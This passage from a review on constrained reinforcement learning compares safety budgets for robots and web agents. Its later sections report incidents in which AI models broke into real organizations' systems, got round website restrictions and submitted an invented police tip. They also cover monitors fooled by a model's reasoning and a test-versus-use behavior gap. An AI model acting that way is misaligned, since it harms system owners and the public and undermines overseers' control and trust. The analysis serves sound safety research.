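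| Method | Level I: completed | Level I: completed without collision | Level II: completed | Level II: completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| Imitation with an action filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo had a clear lead on Level I and almost none on Level II. Even on Level I, SafeVLA and SafeDojo each avoided collisions in about 83% of the tasks they completed, so SafeDojo led because it completed more tasks, not because it completed a larger share of them safely.

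The filter in the table, a type of shield, comes from *VLSA* (2025), which criticizes SafeVLA for having no mechanism to enforce limits while the robot operates. *ShieldVLA* (2026) similarly objects that SafeVLA limits only expected total cost. The filter raised the collision-free share of completed Level I tasks from 75% to 88%, but the robot completed far fewer tasks. This comparison comes from the SafeDojo researchers, and the filter might do better with more careful calibration.

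SafeDojo's budget is hard to interpret because it limits an average of the 16 highest contact probabilities, which can't be converted into collisions per task. The selected policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

The multiplier also had little time to adjust, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates and, at a predicted cost of 0.101, each update lowers it by only about 0.005. The starting value therefore mattered a lot. On one task, raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced collision-free completions from 58% to 26%. The designer still had to search for a good penalty, as with a fixed weight.

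On five tasks with real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts, and 70% without a collision. The number of trials was small, and the cost labels did not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

### A budget that holds midway

Even with a perfect contact sensor, a limit on expected cost applies only to the expectation at the start of an episode. Suppose the delivery robot meets a crowd on 10% of its trips, collides with probability 0.2 when it does, and never collides otherwise. Its expected cost at the start of a trip is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, which equals the budget. Once it has met a crowd, its expected cost is 0.2, ten times the budget, but driving on still satisfies the constraint.

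Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the limit to hold again at every point the agent can reach:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, c_t + \gamma\, c_{t+1} + \gamma^2 c_{t+2} + \cdots \mid h_t \right] \le \theta(s_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, and $\theta(s_t)$ is the current state's limit on future cost. With a limit of 0.02 in every state, the robot would have to wait or turn back when it met the crowd.

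This stricter rule can require memory. Suppose a software agent reaches the same payment page from two kinds of task, one that permits spending and one that forbids it. Paying earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. If the agent sees only the page, it must never pay, because its task might forbid spending. If it remembers its instructions, it can pay when they permit it. In Gan and Mandal's version of this problem, the two kinds of task correspond to two equally likely starting points, and memory raises the best return from 0 to $\gamma/2$.

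Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. For policies with memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, and that policy exceeds each limit by at most a chosen margin. The algorithm needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, which nobody has for an agent on the open web. Their argument is theoretical and concerns the form of the constraint rather than how any deployed agent behaves.

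### New budgets without retraining

An operator may want to tighten a budget after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a network trained on records of a teacher exploring many tasks under different budgets. The network then adapts to a new task through in-context learning, which means its weights stay fixed and it takes its own recent history and remaining budget as input.

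An addition called A-Lag adjusts a multiplier while the agent is in use. If $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of action $a$, the agent chooses actions with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)} .$$

Suppose two actions are equally likely at first and have predicted costs of 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 2$, the probability of the action with cost 1 falls from 50% to 12%. The standard rule updates $\lambda$ after each episode. A-Lag lowered average cost in all five simulated environments tested, but it also lowered return in four of them.

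The multiplier starts at zero, so it begins to correct the agent only after an episode has gone over budget. That is acceptable for a simulated runner that can start again, but Gao and colleagues note that a real failure may damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue with its plan. The cost predictor also predicts only one step ahead, so it can miss an action that is harmless now but leads to harm later. The method doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget.

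### Web agents and the cost of requests

For web agents, researchers have applied constraints mainly to resources. In *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained agents to extract information, compare prices, fill in forms and move between pages. The costs were the number of requests, the delay, and a penalty for failures such as an invalid form submission. Each cost had its own multiplier, and a CVaR term discouraged the worst failures.

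In tests on roughly 800 to 1,500 tasks, the unconstrained agent completed 72.3% of tasks and had a failure rate of 18.2%. The fully constrained agent completed 80.5%, had a failure rate of 12.5%, and used 6 to 8 requests per task instead of 10 to 12.

The budgets probably explain little of this improvement. The paper gives the request limit as 12 in one place and 35 in another. The unconstrained agent was already within both, so the multiplier on requests should have fallen toward zero. The delay limit was 600 milliseconds, and the best agent's delays ranged from 550 to 650, so it may not have met that limit. The failure penalty and the CVaR term are more likely causes, although the experiment doesn't isolate the failure penalty.

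These costs measure wasted effort and failed steps, not harm to anyone, so an agent could submit a false report with one quick, successful request and have almost no recorded cost.

### What a cost would have had to detect

Two disclosures from 2026 show the kinds of situations a more relevant cost function would have to cover. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the real internet.

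Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were not. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

A cost for every intrusion would have penalized the exercise itself, since the task was to break into a practice target. The cost function would have had to depend on whether each system's owner had agreed to the test, which an action alone doesn't reveal. A cost function based on the designers' description of the exercise would have recorded no harm, because that description was wrong.

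A cost model that reads the agent's reasoning could also fail. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that relied on written reasoning caught all but the Mythos 5 case, which they missed because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably detected these behaviors. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it ran the tests.

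Timing would have been another problem. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. A cost that arrives seven months later can't affect the training episode that produced it, although it can inform later training.

Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In a later simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

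Test results can also make an agent look worse than it is in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations with real users. All six did better with real users. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A budget calibrated on test behavior could be too strict or too loose in use.

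Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less severe cases on real websites, some run by government agencies. Most involved working around a restriction. In another case, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) identifies the submission as an invented police tip. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal.

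A cost like the one Ma and colleagues use could encourage such behavior. The agent incurs a failure penalty when a restriction blocks its request. Getting around the restriction avoids that penalty and may reduce the number of requests needed, so the agent's recorded cost falls. A suitable cost function would have to penalize actions that the site's owner or the agent's operator meant to prevent, even when those actions succeed. For the police tip, it would also have to account for whether the report was true, because the form worked as intended.

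### Do constraints transfer better than rewards?

SafeVLA offers some support for Ray and colleagues' conjecture that rules about what to avoid carry over between tasks better than goals do. With garbled instructions, the robot's success rate at finding objects fell from 86.5% to 29.6%, while its cost rose only from 1.9 to 2.5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, the cost of the robot trained for success alone rose from 12.4 to 41.5, so confusion doesn't automatically make a robot safe.

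The conjecture concerns learned cost functions, but this evidence is about a trained policy. The harms also share a physical sign because most household damage in the simulator begins with unwanted contact, so learning to avoid contact helps with many hazards at once. Even then, a constraint learned from one robot may not suit another with different brakes.

Critics can object that no list of costs will cover an agent with open-ended actions. This objection is strongest against lists of forbidden actions, because an agent can often reach the same result in a way that nobody listed. Designers can avoid much of this problem by defining costs in terms of outcomes or permission. For example, the rule "Do not enter a system without its owner's consent" covers many actions and applies whether the agent is testing security or comparing prices.

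The difficulty then becomes detection, which requires judging consent correctly in situations that nobody anticipated. The September incidents show that both an agent and a monitor can get this wrong. The case for transfer is fairly good for physical contact, at least in simulation, but transfer to software agents remains a conjecture because the constrained web experiments measured resources and failed steps, not unauthorized access.

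Until a cost function can reliably detect such harm, limiting what the agent can reach protects better than a budget. Anthropic believes that the September incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. After the October cases, it suspended live web access in all its internal tests. Isolation doesn't require judging each action, but someone has to check that it works.
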